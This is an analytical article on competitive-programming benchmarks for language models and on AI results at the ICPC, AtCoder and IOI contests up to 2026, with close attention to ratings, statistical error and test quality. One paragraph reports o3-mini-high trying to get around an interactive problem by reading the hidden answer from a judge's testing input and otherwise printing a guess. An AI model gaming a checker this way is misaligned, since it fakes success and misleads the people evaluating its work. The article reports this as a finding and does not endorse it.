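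*Step 3.5 Flash* says that top models do so well in Division 2 that their ratings may be statistical outliers. This is because the rating formula is much more sensitive near a perfect score. Assuming for simplicity that all 53 problems had the same difficulty, solving one more would raise the implied rating by about 13 points for a model that had solved 26, and by about 124 points for a model that had solved 51. A model that solved all 53 would have no finite rating.

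StepFun's method makes its ratings even harder to compare with human ones. It assumes that a model submits every solution at the start of the contest, which removes the time penalty, and it allows eight tries per problem. The engineers say that the ratings may not be comparable with people's and should be used only to compare models with each other. Even those comparisons are unreliable near the top, because one or two problems could account for the 92-point gap between Step 3.5 Flash and Gemini 3 Pro.

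## From mid-2025: harder sets from olympiads and championships

By the spring of 2025 LiveCodeBench was becoming less useful for ranking the leading models. In *ICPC-Eval*, Xu, Hu and colleagues (2025) list LiveCodeBench scores of 67.8% for Gemini 2.5 Pro, 67.4% for o3-mini-high, 66.7% for Grok 3 Mini and 64.3% for DeepSeek-R1. They also gave these models 118 problems from recent university championships, with up to five attempts at each. Of these, o3-mini-high solved 34, Gemini 2.5 Pro 26, DeepSeek-R1 17 and Grok 3 Mini 14. The gap between o3-mini-high and Grok 3 Mini was 0.7 points on LiveCodeBench and 17 points, or more than three standard errors, on the championship problems.

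Several other groups also turned to harder contests. Quan and colleagues had published a forerunner, CodeElo, in January 2025. They took 387 problems from Codeforces and submitted the models' programs to the site itself. Zheng and colleagues followed with LiveCodeBench Pro. *OJBench* takes its problems from the ICPC and China's National Olympiad in Informatics, and *AetherCode* takes its problems from olympiads and university contests around the world. *OIBench* (Zhu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) uses previously unpublished problems, and *LiveOIBench* (Zou, Xiong and colleagues, 2025) uses problems from 14 informatics olympiads.

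| Set | Problems | Hidden tests | Main measure | Best score at release |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CodeElo | 387 from Codeforces | the site's own | rating | 2,029, DeepSeek-R1 (a later test) |
| LiveCodeBench Pro | 584 from Codeforces, ICPC, IOI and similar contests | the contests' own, on online judges | pass@1 and rating | 2,116, o4-mini-high |
| OIBench | 250 unpublished, from coaches | written by the coaches | pass@1 over four programming languages | 36.4%, o4-mini-high |
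| ICPC-Eval | 118 from 11 contests | written by a language model, then checked | solved within five attempts, with feedback | 28.8%, o3-mini-high |
| OJBench | 232 from China's olympiad and the ICPC | official | pass@1 | 46.1% in C++, o4-mini |
| AetherCode | 456 from olympiads and university contests | mostly written by software and 67 experts | pass@1 | 35.5%, o4-mini-high |
| LiveOIBench | 403 from 72 contests in 14 olympiads | official | points and human percentile, best of eight attempts | 82nd percentile, GPT-5 |

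The measures differ too much to compare scores between rows, but they all left room for better models to score higher. Ordinary models score near the bottom of the scale on the new sets. GPT-4o solved 41.9% of LiveCodeBench in 2024, but only 10% of OJBench in C++, 4.4% of AetherCode, 3.4% of ICPC-Eval and under 3% of OIBench.

### How LiveCodeBench Pro chose its problems

Zheng and colleagues left out LeetCode because of the risk of contamination and because, they say, many of its problems test how fast someone can write routine code or whether they know a library function, so a high score can hide weak reasoning. Their 584 problems date from before 25 April 2025 and come from Codeforces, every level of the ICPC, the IOI and the national contests that select its teams, and a few university contests.

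The researchers collected each problem while its contest was still running, before anyone had posted a solution. This protects against contamination and against web search, which can find solutions to problems newer than a model's training data. But the protection lasts only while the problems are new, so a model released in 2026 may have trained on all 584.

The tiers follow the Codeforces difficulty rating. A world-class contestant can typically solve an Easy problem, rated up to 2,000, in about 15 minutes with textbook techniques. A Medium problem, rated up to 3,000, requires combining two or more known algorithms with nontrivial mathematical reasoning. More than 99.9% of participants fail to solve a Hard problem, rated above 3,000, and sometimes nobody solves one during the contest. The average rating in the set is 1,827, so probably more than half of the problems are Easy.

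### Zero on the hard tier

Zheng and colleagues tested 20 models with one attempt per problem. Every published percentage for the Easy and Medium tiers corresponds to a whole number of problems out of 71, so the main results cover only part of the collection.

| Model | Easy (71) | Medium (71) | Hard | Rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o4-mini-high | 59 (83.1%) | 38 (53.5%) | 0% | 2,116 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 50 (70.4%) | 18 (25.4%) | 0% | 1,992 |
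| o3-mini | 55 (77.5%) | 12 (16.9%) | 0% | 1,777 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 40 (56.3%) | 7 (9.9%) | 0% | 1,442 |
| GPT-4o | 7 (9.9%) | 0 | 0% | 592 |

All 20 models scored 0% on the Hard tier, so it could not distinguish even o4-mini-high from GPT-4o, whose ratings differ by about 1,500 points. Readers also can't work out the tier's size from these scores, because zero out of any number is 0%.

The zero adds very little to what the ratings already show, though it became one of the headline findings, as evidence that models fail where expert humans still excel. A solver rated 2,116 has a 0.6% chance on a problem rated 3,000, and less on anything harder. Given 50 problems rated 3,000, a person with that rating would solve none of them about three times in four. The result shows that o4-mini-high was far below the level of the best human contestants, but not that models do worse on hard problems than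 people with the same ratings.

The Medium tier separated the top models most clearly. o4-mini-high led Gemini 2.5 Pro by 20 problems on that tier, or 3.6 standard errors, but by nine on the Easy tier, or 1.8 standard errors. Ten of the 20 models solved no Medium problems, however, so only the Easy tier could rank them.

Allowing ten attempts per problem instead of one raised o4-mini's rating at its medium reasoning setting from 1,793 to 2,334, but the model still solved no Hard problems. The researchers gave o4-mini-high only three attempts, partly because each pass through the problems cost about $200.

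### How the rating works

Codeforces rates people by their places in contests. Zheng and colleagues instead look for the rating that best explains a model's list of successes and failures. If π_i(r) is the chance that a solver rated r solves problem i under the usual formula, and y_i is 1 for an accepted program and 0 for a rejected one, they choose the r that maximises

L(r) = Σ [y_i ln π_i(r) + (1 − y_i) ln(1 − π_i(r))] − (r − μ)² / (2σ²).

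The sum measures how well the rating r fits the results. The last term is a prior, which assumes in advance that ratings follow a bell curve with centre μ and spread σ. It pulls extreme estimates towards the centre and keeps the rating finite even when a model solves every problem.

The method corrects for problem difficulty, which a pass rate does not. o4-mini-high solved 75% of the problems that use two pointers, a simple scanning technique, and 37% of those that need a segment tree, a structure for answering questions about stretches of a list. The two-pointer problems had an average rating of 1,777 and the segment-tree problems 2,629. A 75% success rate puts a solver 191 points above the problems, at about 1,970, and a 37% rate puts it 92 points below, at about 2,540. The published ratings are 1,923 and 2,495, so the model was much better at segment trees despite the lower pass rate.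 The set has only 22 two-pointer problems, so that rating has a standard error of at least 85 points, but the 572-point gap is too large for that error to explain.

Zheng and colleagues also say that a model earns a higher rating by solving harder problems, even if its pass rate is the same as another model's. That is true only if the two models attempted different problems. At the best-fitting r, the slope of L is zero, which gives

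Σ y_i = Σ π_i(r) + (400 / ln 10) × (r − μ)/σ².

This equation uses only the total from each model's results, so two models that attempt the same problems and solve the same number get the same rating, even if they solved different ones.

This makes the published table puzzling. Gemini 2.5 Pro solved 68 of the 142 Easy and Medium problems and o3-mini solved 67, yet their ratings are 215 points apart. On a test of this size, one more solved problem should raise a rating by roughly ten points. The ratings must come from a different list of problems than the pass rates, perhaps a longer one from Codeforces.

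The ratings also depend on the type of contest. o4-mini-high's rating was 2,235 in Codeforces' educational rounds, which use standard techniques, and 1,840 in rounds open to all contestants. If the formula described the model well, the two ratings would be about equal. The model's overall rating of 2,116 therefore depends on the mix of contests in the set.

### What the medallists found

Anyone who has submitted a correct program for a Codeforces problem can edit its topic tags, even if they copied the program, and some users mislabel problems on purpose. Zheng and colleagues therefore had a strong competitor retag every problem and at least one other expert check the tags. They also marked each topic as depending mainly on knowledge, logic or a key observation.

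*Group Projects*, from Codeforces, is one of their examples of a problem that depends on logic. The solver must count the ways to split a list of numbers into groups so that the total imbalance is at most t. A group's imbalance is its largest number minus its smallest. For the numbers 1, 2 and 4 and t = 2, three of the five possible splits qualify: every number alone (total 0), 1 paired with 2 (total 1), and 2 paired with 4 (total 2).

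A fast program sorts the numbers and goes through them in order, keeping track of how many groups are still open. Moving from one number to the next adds the gap between them, multiplied by the number of open groups, to a running total. This total never falls, so the program can drop any partial split whose total already exceeds t. None of these ideas is surprising, but the solver has to find and combine them all.

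The labels also show where long reasoning helps. DeepSeek-R1, which is built on DeepSeek-V3, was rated nearly 1,400 points above V3 on combinatorics and about 700 points above it on segment trees. Its gain on game theory was almost the smallest of any topic, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet did slightly worse there with its reasoning mode on. The set has only 27 game-theory problems, so the difference between two ratings on that topic has a standard error of at least 95 points. Claude's small loss may be due to chance, but R1's gains on combinatorics and segment trees are too large to be explained that way.

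The medallists then read 125 failed programs from o3-mini and 125 from human contestants with similar ratings. They recorded the judge's verdict, whether the idea or the code was at fault, and whether the program failed the examples printed in the problem statement. Compared with the people, o3-mini had:

- 34 more errors in the logic of the algorithm
- 25 fewer errors in the logic of the implementation
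- 45 more programs that failed the printed examples.

The standard error of each difference is at most eight, so luck doesn't explain the differences, but their meaning is less clear. Both groups contain 125 failures, so a solver who makes few coding mistakes must have a larger share of failures from bad ideas. This means o3-mini may not have had bad ideas more often per attempt than the people did. Its failures on printed examples mostly reflect a lack of tools, because people can run the examples before submitting and o3-mini couldn't. The analysis covers only one model, although the researchers say quick checks of others suggested the same pattern.

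Zhu and colleagues more directly separated finding a method from coding it. They had DeepSeek-R1 turn the official solutions to their 250 problems into pseudocode, an outline of the program in no particular programming language, and gave it to the models with the problem statement. o4-mini-high's score rose from 36.4% to 51.7%, and GPT-4o's from 2.7% to 21.5%, which shows that finding the method was a large part of the difficulty. But o4-mini-high still failed almost half of the problems, so turning an outline into a fast, correct program was also hard. Some of the outlines may have been unclear or wrong, which would make the models look worse at coding than they were.

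On interactive problems, o3-mini-high sometimes tried to get around the task. One problem from the 2025 ICPC Asia Pacific Championship requires the program to work out a hidden expression by querying the judge. Some judges have a testing mode in which the input contains the hidden answer. o3-mini-high wrote a program that looked for the answer there, printed it if found, and otherwise printed a fixed guess. The real judge doesn't reveal the answer this way, so strong hidden tests reject the program, but a careless local copy of the judge might accept it.

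### Partial credit and human percentiles

Pass-or-fail scoring treats a program that solves most of a problem the same as one that solves nothing. Olympiads instead award points for subtasks, and the early ones usually have smaller inputs or other simplifying limits. LiveOIBench, by Zou and colleagues, keeps these points. Each model writes eight programs per problem, and the highest-scoring one counts. LiveOIBench then adds up the model's points for each contest and uses the official results to calculate the share of human contestants it beat.

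By this measure, GPT-5 beat 82% of contestants on average. It would have won a gold medal, defined here as a top-10% finish, in 36 of the 72 contests. It fully solved 254 of the 403 problems (63%) and earned 67% of the available points.

Subtasks make a problem more informative because they act as several problems of different difficulty. Suppose a problem has four subtasks rated 1,400, 1,800, 2,200 and 2,600, and anyone who solves one can also solve the easier ones. Full marks then require solving the 2,600 subtask. The table uses the rating formula to compare how much the result reveals about a solver's strength with and without partial credit. One unit is the information from a pass-or-fail problem rated exactly at the solver's level.

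| Solver's rating | Full marks or nothing | Four subtasks |
|---|---|---|
| 1,600 | 1% | 112% |
| 2,000 | 12% | 112% |
| 2,600 | 100% | 107% |
| 3,000 | 33% | 33% |

For a solver rated 2,000, one problem with subtasks is worth about nine without them. Subtasks add nothing for a solver rated 3,000, because that solver nearly always gets the easier ones. Partial credit therefore helps a test measure weaker solvers but doesn't raise its ceiling. Real subtasks don't follow the formula this neatly, but the pattern should hold.

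The ranking of models can also depend on the measure. GPT-OSS-120B, an open-weight OpenAI model, fully solved 47.8% of the problems, compared with 44.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. But Gemini earned slightly more of the points (51.3% against 49.2%) and beat 72% of contestants on average, compared with 60% for GPT-OSS-120B. The gap in full solutions is smaller than its standard error, so the share of contestants beaten is probably the better guide here.

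GPT-5's 82% is an average over contests with very different fields, and beating 82% of the entrants in one country's olympiad is not the same as beating 82% at the IOI. The sample is the 72 contests, not the 403 problems, so the average has a standard error of up to 4.6 points. Zou and colleagues say that GPT-5 falls short of the top contestants, who usually place above the 90th percentile. That is almost true by definition, because the paper identifies the top contestants after each contest. No single person sat all 72, so nobody knows what percentile a typical gold medallist would average.

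Zou and colleagues found no drop in scores after the models' training cutoffs and no other sign of contamination. But they compared scores by quarter, and 403 problems over ten quarters is only about 40 per quarter. The difference between two quarters therefore has a standard error of around 11 points, so moderate contamination could easily go unnoticed.

### The dispute over tests

CodeElo and LiveCodeBench Pro relied on online judges because Codeforces has very strong hidden tests. Expert testers check these tests before each contest, and during the contest participants can "hack" each other by submitting an input that breaks an accepted program. The site adds every successful hack to the tests.

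Few people can use this approach. *AetherCode* points out that Codeforces forbids automated programs on its judging pages and limits how often anyone can submit. Zou and colleagues add that thousands of submissions from models could overload the site. Results were also difficult to repeat. In 2025, Zheng and colleagues asked outsiders to email in answers from their own models for judging. They list the lack of their own test generator as a limitation.

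The alternative is to run tests locally, but weak tests accept wrong programs. To measure how often, AetherCode's developers collected more than 30,000 human-written programs, with at least five correct and 20 wrong ones for each problem. They had a pair of software agents write the tests, one producing inputs and the other checking that each input obeyed the problem's limits. People corrected the checking programs. The resulting tests accepted every correct program and rejected 89.9% of the wrong ones.

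Tests that miss a tenth of wrong programs inflate scores considerably on a hard set, where most programs are wrong. A model that actually solves 30% of the problems would score 30% + 0.101 × 70%, or about 37%. AetherCode's developers therefore hired 67 experienced competitors, most with Codeforces ratings above 2,000, to write tests for the wrong programs that earlier tests had missed. The final tests caught all of them.

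The experts wrote the tests to defeat these particular programs, so the 100% figure doesn't show how many new wrong programs would get through. The collected programs also came from people, and Zheng and colleagues' comparison suggests that models make different mistakes. A better check would be to hide a fifth of the wrong programs from the experts and count how many the final tests catch. AetherCode's developers took a step in this direction by having a review team, whose members each had at least three ICPC gold medals, write more wrong and slow programs and add tests for cases the other experts had missed.

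Xu and colleagues had less labour available, so they had Gemini 2.5 Pro write programs that produce random inputs and awkward special cases, then ran an accepted solution to get the right outputs. They kept a set of tests only if it rejected programs that had already failed on an online judge. They describe the result as having zero false positives, but, as with AetherCode's 100%, this covers only the wrong programs available.

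Official tests avoid much of the problem. Many olympiads publish theirs after the contest, so Zou and colleagues could judge programs locally by the same standard that the human contestants faced. They also ran the organisers' own solutions to check their judge. This approach limits the choice of contests to those with public tests and, for national olympiads, English problem statements. OJBench also uses official tests, but it leaves out problems with several valid answers if they need a special checking program, because those programs are often unavailable and hard to write.

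Some of the criticism of older tests is too harsh. Zou and colleagues write that nearly 50% of the programs CodeContests accepted were false positives, but most of those were correct, just too slow.

Inspect Evals, a collection of test code from the UK AI Security Institute, now includes a version of LiveCodeBench Pro by Zheng and colleagues, with a judge that anyone can install and run locally. GPT-4.1 mini solved 25 of 89 Easy problems from early 2025 (28.1%) in this local version, against 20 of 71 (28.2%) in the original results. The match is reassuring, but each score has a standard error of about five points, so the local tests could still be somewhat more lenient. The local version also skips missing tests, and it has no tests for problems from July to September 2025.

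Local judging also allows researchers to change the rules. *Beyond Confidence* (2026), a study of whether models can predict their own performance, uses 332 LiveCodeBench Pro problems from the first half of 2025. Part of its analysis counts a problem as solved if the program passes at least half of the tests. That may be fine for studying predictions, but a contest judge would reject many of those programs, so the results would not be comparable with the benchmark's original scores.

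### Higher ceilings, larger chance errors

Hard contests produce few problems. LiveCodeBench Pro gained 332 problems in six months, or about 55 a month, mostly thanks to Codeforces. AetherCode, which excludes Codeforces, has 456 problems from 17 months of contests, or about 27 a month. LiveOIBench covers 14 olympiads but has only about 13 problems a month.

With fewer problems, only larger gaps between models are detectable. The table assumes that the weaker of two models solves 35% of a set, that each model has one attempt per problem, and that the test has 80% power and does not pair the models' results by problem.

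| Set | Problems | Smallest gap detected |
|---|---|---|
| ICPC-Eval | 118 | 18 points |
| OJBench | 232 | 13 points |
| OIBench | 250 | 12 points |
| LiveOIBench | 403 | 10 points |
| AetherCode | 456 | 9 points |
| A set the size of LiveCodeBench | 1,000 | 6 points |

This doesn't make the small sets worse, because the gaps between models are also larger on hard problems. If two models are 200 rating points apart, the stronger one solves 96.6% of problems that the weaker one solves 90% of the time, and a researcher needs about 220 problems to detect the difference. On problems that the weaker one solves 25% of the time, the stronger one solves 51%, and 50 problems are enough. About 226 hard problems therefore distinguish the models as well as a thousand easy ones. For models near the top of LiveCodeBench, AetherCode and LiveOIBench are clearly better tests, OJBench is about as good, and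 ICPC-Eval is probably too small. This calculation treats all the problems in a set as equally difficult and ignores grading errors, which distort results most near the ceiling.

Some of the rankings at release rest on small differences. On ICPC-Eval, o3-mini-high solved eight more problems than Gemini 2.5 Pro, a lead of only 1.2 standard errors. Xu and colleagues also report that gold-medal teams solved an average of 7.5 problems per contest, compared with 4.0 for bronze-medal teams and 3.1 for o3-mini-high. But they removed 21 of their original 139 problems, including those that depended on pictures or interaction. If the human figures cover the whole contests, the comparison is slightly unfair to the models.

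On OJBench, the leader depends on the programming language. Gemini 2.5 Pro solved 38.9% of problems in Python to o4-mini's 33.3%, but o4-mini led in C++ by 46.1% to 44.3%. Python programs run more slowly, and o4-mini scored nearly 13 points higher in C++, more than twice the largest gap between the two models. *OJBench* describes its 117 hard problems as effective at separating the top reasoning models. Gemini 2.5 Pro solved 9.5% of them and o4-mini 5.8%, but a difference of about four problems is weak support for that claim.

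The uncertainties that Zhu and colleagues report for every score on their 250 problems are too small. They give DeepSeek-R1 a score of 20.5%, plus or minus 0.55 points. Each model answered every problem in four programming languages and from both a Chinese and an English statement, which makes 2,000 answers per model. Even if those answers were independent, the standard error would be 0.9 points. Because they come from only 250 problems, it could be as large as 2.6. Zhu and colleagues sensibly say that they don't aim to rank close rivals and point instead to the gap between reasoning models, which averaged 21.4%, and ordinary ones, which averaged 3.6%. That gap is much larger than any reasonable error bar.

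Keeping problems private also helps only briefly. Zhu and colleagues checked that none of their problems were online before release, then published all of them with solutions. They argue that leaks would do little harm, because adding 100 of the problems to a model's training data barely improved its results. But they used ordinary, small-scale fine-tuning, and they acknowledge that they did not test reinforcement learning, which is how companies train reasoning models.

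Scores on small subgroups are the least reliable results from any of these sets. *AetherCode* has 159 easy, 145 medium and 132 hard problems, plus 20 "extreme" ones that no human contestant solved during the contest. It singles out o4-mini-high and Gemini 2.5 Pro as two of only three models that can solve extreme problems. Each model made four attempts at each problem, so their scores of 3.8% and 2.5% amount to three and two successes in 80 attempts each.

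## Late 2025 to 2026: models reach the top of human contests

The olympiad and championship sets of 2025 left room for higher scores, and models' scores on them rose steeply over the next year. AI companies also began running their systems in live contests. By August 2026, AI systems had outscored the best human contestants at the ICPC World Finals, the AtCoder World Tour Finals and the IOI.

### Scores on LiveCodeBench Pro and ICPC-Eval

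In June 2026 Codesota, a site that collects published scores, listed models on the rating scale that Zheng and colleagues set up for LiveCodeBench Pro. The table adds o4-mini-high, the best model when the benchmark came out, and gives each model's chance of solving a problem rated 3,000, where the Hard tier begins, calculated with the rating formula.

| Model | Released | Rating | Chance on a problem rated 3,000 |
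|---|---|---|---|
| o4-mini-high | April 2025 | 2,116 | 0.6% |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 2,176 | 0.9% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | November 2025 | 2,439 | 4% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | February 2026 | 2,887 | 34% |

If these ratings are right, the Hard tier, on which all 20 original models scored zero, became useful for comparing models within a year. But some other entries on the list are hard to believe. It rates o3 at 1,010 and o4-mini at 2,092, although OpenAI released the two together and they have similar abilities. It also rates DeepSeek-R1 nearly 300 points lower than the original test did. The list probably mixes results from different problems or test conditions, so the general rise is more reliable than the size of any one gap.

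Scores on the Easy tier are close to the maximum. Wizwand's *competitive programming*, another collection of published results, lists best scores of 96.6% on Easy problems from the first quarter of 2025 and 94.8% on those from the second. The first score corresponds to 86 of 89 problems. A better model could solve at most three more, but the coin-toss test needs at least six wins, so this tier can no longer show that a new model is better than the leader. ICPC-Eval has more room for improvement, with the best score rising from 34 of 118 problems at release to 57.

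Scores from a single tester are easier to compare. Ficek, Narenthiran and colleagues (2026), in *Post-Training Language Models for Gold-Medal Performance in Coding Competitions*, ran ten open-weight models through the same grading code with one attempt per problem. They averaged LiveCodeBench Pro scores over eight runs and the two contest scores over 1,000 runs. Eight of the models are shown here:

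| Model | LiveCodeBench Pro | ICPC 2025 (12 problems) | IOI 2025 (share of 600 points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.2 | 83.8% | 65.7% | 66.0% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 78.2% | 69.6% | 56.8% |
| Nemotron-3-Ultra | 72.6% | 54.0% | 45.5% |
| Nemotron-3-Nano-CC | 71.6% | 51.0% | 48.5% |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 69.5% | 65.8% | 55.3% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 66.4% | 45.8% | 40.7% |
| Qwen3.6-35B | 58.4% | 32.0% | 40.8% |
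| Nemotron-3-Nano | 17.6% | 16.9% | 21.7% |

The three tests give similar results on which models are strong and which are weak, but they differ on the order at the top. GLM-5.2 leads DeepSeek V4 Pro by 5.6 points on LiveCodeBench Pro and trails it by 3.9 on the ICPC problems. Even after a thousand runs, the choice of twelve problems gives a score near 66% a standard error of about 8 points if difficulty is spread evenly. The error can reach 14 points if the model always solves some problems and never solves the others.

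Nano-CC is the small model Nemotron-3-Nano with extra training for contests. Ficek and colleagues collected 22,000 old problems, had DeepSeek V4 Flash write 1.2 million worked solutions, trained the model on them, and then added a stage of reinforcement learning. The model's score on LiveCodeBench Pro rose from 17.6% to 71.6%, higher than DeepSeek V4 Flash's. Memorised answers are an unlikely explanation, because the researchers had removed the test problems from the training data and searched for duplicates. But a company can now raise a contest score by 54 points by training only on contest problems, so the score is weaker evidence of a model's other abilities than it used to be. Ficek and colleagues warn that their findings may not extend beyond competitive programming.

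### The ICPC World Finals of 2025

At the 2025 finals in Baku on 4 September, 139 university teams had five hours to solve twelve problems. OpenAI and Google each ran a system on the same problems.

OpenAI's system solved all twelve problems at the ICPC finals. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI outperforms humans and Google at the world's top collegiate programming contest* (2025), it received the same PDF as the students, had five hours, and sent its programs to an official ICPC judge. It combined several general reasoning models, which OpenAI says it had not trained specially for the contest. GPT-5, which was already public, solved eleven problems, and TechRepublic's *OpenAI and Google DeepMind Outshine Students at World’s Top Coding Contest* (2025) reports that its first submission was correct on each. An unreleased experimental model solved the last problem on its ninth submission. The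 best human team, from St. Petersburg State University, solved eleven, according to AiNews' *Google and OpenAI Models Outperform Humans at ICPC Coding Finals*.

*Gemini achieves gold-medal level at the International Collegiate Programming Contest World Finals* (Lin and Cheng, 2025) describes how an advanced version of Google's Gemini 2.5 Deep Think solved ten problems. The system competed remotely and started ten minutes after the students. Several copies of the model proposed solutions, ran code and tests in a terminal, and improved their programs using all the attempts so far. The system solved eight problems in 45 minutes and two more within three hours, which would have placed it second. The ICPC confirmed that the solutions were correct but did not check the system itself. Subscribers could use only a lighter version.

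One of the ten problems Gemini solved was Problem C, which no university team solved. The task is to fill a set of reservoirs with liquid as fast as possible through a network of ducts. Each duct can be open, closed or partly open, so there are infinitely many settings. Gemini's solution gives each reservoir a priority value. For any fixed set of priorities, dynamic programming finds the best duct settings. The minimax theorem from game theory then turns the task into a search for the priorities that restrict the flow most. The search space is bowl-shaped, so the program can find the bottom by repeatedly narrowing the range.

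OpenAI's lead of twelve problems to ten is too small to rank the two systems. They differed on only two problems, and if a coin toss had decided each one, OpenAI's system would still have won both about one time in four. Human rankings also depended on very few problems, since nine solved problems were enough for the last gold medal and eleven for first place.

The next ICPC finals would have given a second comparison in 2026. Dubai Media Office announced them for November of that year, with Google and OpenAI among the sponsors, but ICPC now gives the dates as 4 to 9 April 2027.

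### The AtCoder finals of July 2026

AtCoder's World Tour Finals bring a small group of the world's best competitive programmers to Tokyo. In 2026 OpenAI sponsored the event and entered a system in an exhibition match in both divisions.

The algorithm division has problems with exact answers, like those in the tests described so far. Twelve human finalists had seven hours for five problems. AtCoder's *World Tour Finals 2026 Algorithm* (2026) lists A and B at 900 points each, C at 1,500, and D and E at 2,500 each. Contestants learn during the contest whether each program is correct. A wrong attempt adds five minutes to their time, which matters only for breaking ties on points.

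OpenAI's system solved all five problems in an AtCoder contest and scored 8,300 points, while the runner-up scored 4,300 (The Decoder, *OpenAI's AI beats every human at AtCoder, a top competitive programming contest*, 2026). The system had no internet access. Borys Minaiev, who works on reasoning models at OpenAI, described it as a model comparable to GPT-5.6, which OpenAI released that week, with a small program around it that let it use more computation. The article doesn't give the amount of computation or the number of candidate programs.

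Problems D and E were unusually difficult even for AtCoder. Two hours into the contest, the system had failed on both several times, and it solved D only after about three hours. Minaiev said that in tests on earlier contests it typically solved everything in under an hour. He also said that six months earlier, OpenAI's systems could not have solved most of these problems.

In the heuristic division, contestants look for the best answer to an open-ended task. According to AtCoder's *World Tour Finals 2026 Heuristic* (2026), contestants had two days to work on one problem, had to wait at least five minutes between submissions, and were ranked on inputs that nobody had seen during the contest. Understanding AI's *An OpenAI model crushed top human programmers at a world coding competition* (2026) reports that the organisers chose a problem meant to favour people, but OpenAI's system won easily.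 Przemysław Dębiak, known as Psyho, had narrowly beaten an OpenAI model in the ten-hour final of 2025. He guessed that in 2026 people would have needed at least a few more days to match the system's score.

Like OpenAI, Sakana AI had a strong system for this kind of contest. Its agent, which used several companies' models, had already won an ordinary four-hour AtCoder heuristic contest against 804 people.

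### How much repeated attempts and feedback add

Olympiads allow 50 submissions per problem and report the score on each subtask, so a system can use this feedback to improve later submissions. OpenAI's system placed sixth among 330 human contestants at the 2025 IOI, up from the middle of the field a year earlier. Ficek and colleagues published enough detail about their own systems to show how much of a score comes from the model and how much from repeated submissions.

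Their method, GenCorrect, works in five rounds. In each round the model writes up to 200 candidate programs for a problem. Software discards those that do not compile and picks ten that differ as much as possible, so that the submissions don't all repeat the same mistake. The judge returns the subtask scores for these ten. In the next round the model sees the best score so far on each subtask and three earlier programs, chosen to keep the subtasks already solved, to work on the missing ones and to provide variety. The five rounds use up the 50 submissions.

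The scores on the six problems of IOI 2025 are below, out of 600 points. Ultra-CC is a much larger model than Nano-CC and had less extra training.

| Method | Candidates per problem | Judged per problem | Nano-CC | Ultra-CC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One attempt | 1 | 1 | 291 | 304 |
| First round | 200 | 10 | 361 | 344 |
| All five rounds | 1,000 | 50 | 468 | 502 |
| 200 attempts, no feedback | 200 | 200 | 461 | 505 |

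The threshold for a gold medal was 438.3 points. Both models fall well short of it with one attempt at each problem but pass it with five rounds. The repeated attempts add 177 points to Nano-CC's score, slightly more than the 161 points that all the extra training added to the original model's 130.

Feedback accounts for only part of the 177 points. Choosing ten programs out of 200 adds about 70 before the model has seen any verdict. The other 108 come from the four later rounds, which bring feedback but also 800 more candidates and 40 more submissions, and the experiment does not separate these effects. The last row shows that the scores are almost the same as with five rounds when the judge marks all 200 candidates and counts the best result on each subtask. GenCorrect's main achievement is therefore to match with 50 submissions what would otherwise take 200, more than any contestant may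 make, though it generates five times as many programs to do so.

On the ICPC problems, the gain comes sooner and then levels off. Nano-CC solves about 6.1 of the twelve with one attempt each, 8.6 after the first round and 9.4 after the fifth. Ultra-CC reaches 9.6 after two rounds and stays there. Ficek and colleagues suggest that the ICPC judge, which only accepts or rejects a program, gives the models less feedback than subtask scores do.

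At the other extreme, *How Prompt Style Affects AI Accuracy and Speed in Competitive Programming* (2026) compares human results on three IOI problems with those of an AI system that submitted one program and received no feedback. The system beat the average contestant by 28.6 points out of 100 on one problem. On the other two it scored below average and got less than half of the gold medallists' average. Contestants' scores are based on their best submission for each subtask, so the paper rightly does not treat the comparison as head-to-head.

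### IOI 2026

The 2026 IOI took place in Tashkent in August, with nearly 400 contestants. Ficek and colleagues ran a version of Ultra-CC during the contest, before the problems became public, and it scored 535.4 out of 600. The gold threshold was 361.12, and the best contestant, Xu Qiwen of China, scored 498.27. Global Times' *China tops medal table at International Olympiad in Informatics* (2026) also reports Xu's score.

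The system had the same time and submission limits as the contestants, with two five-hour sessions of three problems each and up to 50 submissions per problem, at most one a minute. It had no internet access but could run code locally. It was not an official entrant, and the IOI did not supervise the run. The model was not public during the contest, but the researchers plan to release it.

The system used up to 760 of NVIDIA's GB300 processors at once and wrote up to 1,800 candidate solutions per problem, 1,000 of them in the last round. To choose among those 1,000, the model wrote programs that generated 100 test inputs and a script to score the results. Ficek and colleagues also stored the model's numbers less precisely, which made it write 3.7 times as fast but lowered its score for a single attempt on the IOI 2025 problems from 59.4% to 52.8%. They accepted the lower score because they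 expected that having more candidates would help more than having better ones. They describe the result as a comparison under the same time and submission limits, but not with equal resources.

The score from one run on six problems depends a lot on chance. After the contest the researchers ran their standard method, with 200 candidates in every round, five times on the same problems. The scores averaged 521.7 and ranged from 495.0 to 545.8, and the lowest would have put the system behind Xu. The range suggests a standard deviation of about 22 points, in which case a single run of the standard method would beat Xu's score about six times in seven. The live run scored 14 points above the average. Ficek and colleagues call this consistent with a benefit from the special preparations, but a difference that small could easily be luck.

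Chance also favoured the humans, because the winner's score is the highest of nearly 400 and so usually includes some good luck. A system that beats that score has probably also beaten what the winner would score on another day.

### Public models on a November 2026 Codeforces round

The systems in the live contests used a lot of computation or models that were not yet public. A small test in November 2026 was closer to ordinary use. In NetEase's *冠军熬到109分钟才过的题，GPT 12分钟交对，Claude先写暴力验自己* (2026), the Chinese outlet Xinzhiyuan gave GPT-6.2 Astra, Gemini 4 Neon and Claude Opus 5.5 two problems from a Codeforces round held on 21 November, after the training cutoffs of all three. Each model got one prompt per problem and no internet access.

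The fastest contestant solved the easier problem in 32 minutes, and 58 people solved it during the two-hour round. The three models solved it in seven to nine minutes. Their programs gave the same answers as a slow but reliable program on 2,000 small inputs, and the same answers as each other on larger ones.

Only one of the 519 contestants, the eventual winner, solved the harder problem, after almost 110 minutes. In the problem, two players have pieces of various sizes, and a player can either ram an opposing piece with one of their own or pass. The smaller piece leaves the board, and equal pieces both leave. The program has to determine who wins. It can do this by comparing the players' largest pieces and, if these are equal, how many of that size each player has. A player with pieces of 5 and 5 therefore beats one with 5, 4 and 4, because one 5 survives the exchange and no remaining piece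 can remove it. The program has to look further only if both comparisons are tied.

GPT-6.2 Astra returned a program in 12.5 minutes and Gemini 4 Neon in 15.5 minutes. Both programs agreed with a brute-force check on 10,000 small games. Claude Opus 5.5 had no tools in its first run and returned a command to test its guess, not a program.

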